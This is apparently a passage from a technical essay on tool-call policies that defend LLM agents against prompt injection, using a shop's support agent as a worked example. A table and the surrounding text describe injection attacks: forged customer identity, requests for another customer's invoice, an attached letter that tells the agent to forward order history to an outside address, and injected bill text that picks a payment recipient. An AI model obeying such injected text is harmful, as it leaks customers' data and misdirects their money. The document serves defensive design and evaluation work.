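The query pattern is a single line, broken here to fit. `[0-9]+` matches one or more digits, and `^` and `$` make the pattern cover the whole query. For `run_command`, the shop passes a list of items to the operating system instead of using a shell. `convert-attachment` is the shop's own small program and runs in a sandbox. The shop's software numbers the attachments, so no customer can choose a file name that begins with a dash.

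The notation resembles Progent's, except that Progent's conditions apply only to the text of an argument. They can't be used to determine a file's real location, so `read_file` itself would have to check the location.

The table tests each rule on a legitimate request and an attack:

| Tool | Request | Tool call | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| `run_query` | Ana asks where order 1182 is | The permitted query for order 1182 and customer 78 | Allowed |
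| `run_query` | Attack: the ticket claims to come from customer 77 and asks about an order | The same query for customer 77 | Refused |
| `read_file` | Ana asks how to return a coat | Open `/srv/shop/docs/shared/returns.txt` | Allowed |
| `read_file` | Attack: the ticket asks for another customer's invoice | Open `/srv/shop/docs/customers/77/invoice.pdf` | Refused |
| `send_message` | Ana asks the shop to tell her neighbour, who will take in the parcel, when it will arrive | Email to the neighbour | Refused wrongly |
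| `send_message` | Attack: a letter that Ana received and attached tells the agent to forward her order history | Email to `drop@outsider.example` | Refused |
| `run_command` | Ana attaches a photo that staff can't open | Convert `attachment-1` | Allowed |
| `run_command` | Attack: the ticket asks for a list of files on the server | Run `ls` | Refused |

The agent can still reply to Ana herself, but the policy can't distinguish her neighbour from an attacker. The shop could ask her to log in to its website and confirm the neighbour's address. An attacker with an account could confirm an address in the same way, but under the rules for the other tools, the agent would have only that attacker's own records to send. The greater risk is that Ana confirms an address that came from the malicious letter.

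The policy also permits some harmful messages. For example, the letter could lead the agent to tell Ana that she must pay a return fee to a certain account. The policy would allow this because the recipient is correct and no rule checks the message's content.

The customer number and email address have to come from the login and the account record. Progent's design assumes that the user's request is honest, which is reasonable for a personal assistant, but the shop's tickets come from strangers. A model that wrote rules from the ticket's text might accept the claim to be customer 77 and permit the query. *ToolFence* found a similar weakness in a test of its checks on 285 unauthorised calls. The checks wrongly allowed five, all from one task in which the user's request presented the attacker's account as belonging to a new landlord. Checking the source of the account number couldn't help,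 because the user had supplied it.

### Who writes the rules

Someone who understands the tools has to write the rules, and small mistakes can make them useless. Progent stores its rules in JSON Schema, where a pattern can match any part of a text by default. If the shop left out `^` and `$`, its first rule would accept a longer query that contained the permitted one. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that writing policies by hand is error-prone, even though Progent includes tools that check for some mistakes.

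The benchmarks may understate how much work it takes to write rules. Li and colleagues prepared policies for each benchmark in advance, as did the people who wrote Progent's rules by hand. Four rules are enough for the shop because its agent has a narrow job and the same rules suit almost every ticket. Writing rules for an office assistant with a hundred tools and unpredictable requests would be much harder, which is why several of these systems have a model write them.

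A model can write plausible rules that fail to restrict an important argument. In *Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks*, a user asked an agent to pay the bill in a particular file. The model restricted which file the agent could read but not whom it could pay, so an attacker could choose the recipient by injecting text into the bill. Progent's check on later policy changes wouldn't have helped, because the first policy already allowed the payment.

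Fixed rules can limit the damage from such omissions. In Progent, an organisation can write rules that apply to every task and that rules written by a model can't override. The shop could use such a rule to forbid payments to new accounts and let a model write only the narrower rules for each task.

### Approval and its limits

Rules that are too narrow produce more requests for approval. *ToolFence*, citing research by Anthropic, notes that users accept the vast majority of such requests.

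Progent reduces the number of approval requests by applying stricter rules automatically. On AgentDojo, only 6% of updates needed approval, but a long task can include many updates, and an attack is likely to produce one of the requests that a person has to judge. Progent stopped nearly all the AgentDojo attacks even when it approved every request, so those results don't show how well real users would make these decisions.

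ToolFence has a model, rather than a person, review new permissions. This avoids tiring people but reintroduces a component that an attacker can try to deceive. In the ASB test with Llama 3.3 70B, having a model judge every call was slightly less secure than the full system and slower, taking 3.6 times as long as the unprotected agent, compared with 1.8 times for the full system.

Refusing an action is often better for the shop than asking for approval. If the agent can't email Ana's neighbour, it can pass the ticket to an employee, who will read it as part of normal work.

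### What simulated tools can't reveal

When an agent sends an email in AgentDojo, the program only adds an entry to a simulated mailbox. Such a test can show that the agent wrote to the wrong person, but it can't reveal a path traversal flaw in a real file server or SQL injection in a real database server. An attack success rate of 0% means only that the agent did none of the harmful things the benchmark checks for, and the permitted calls could still be unsafe with real tools.

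Li and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in PACE, which relies on each tool's description of its own effects and can't detect hidden ones. A rule that allowed an agent to add files to a Git repository, for example, would also have allowed the last call in Cyata's attack.

Rules on arguments can still make some coding flaws harder to exploit. If a rule accepts only digits for an order number, an attacker can't use the agent to pass SQL in that argument, even if the database server doesn't check the argument itself. The rule doesn't protect the server if attackers can call it without going through the agent.
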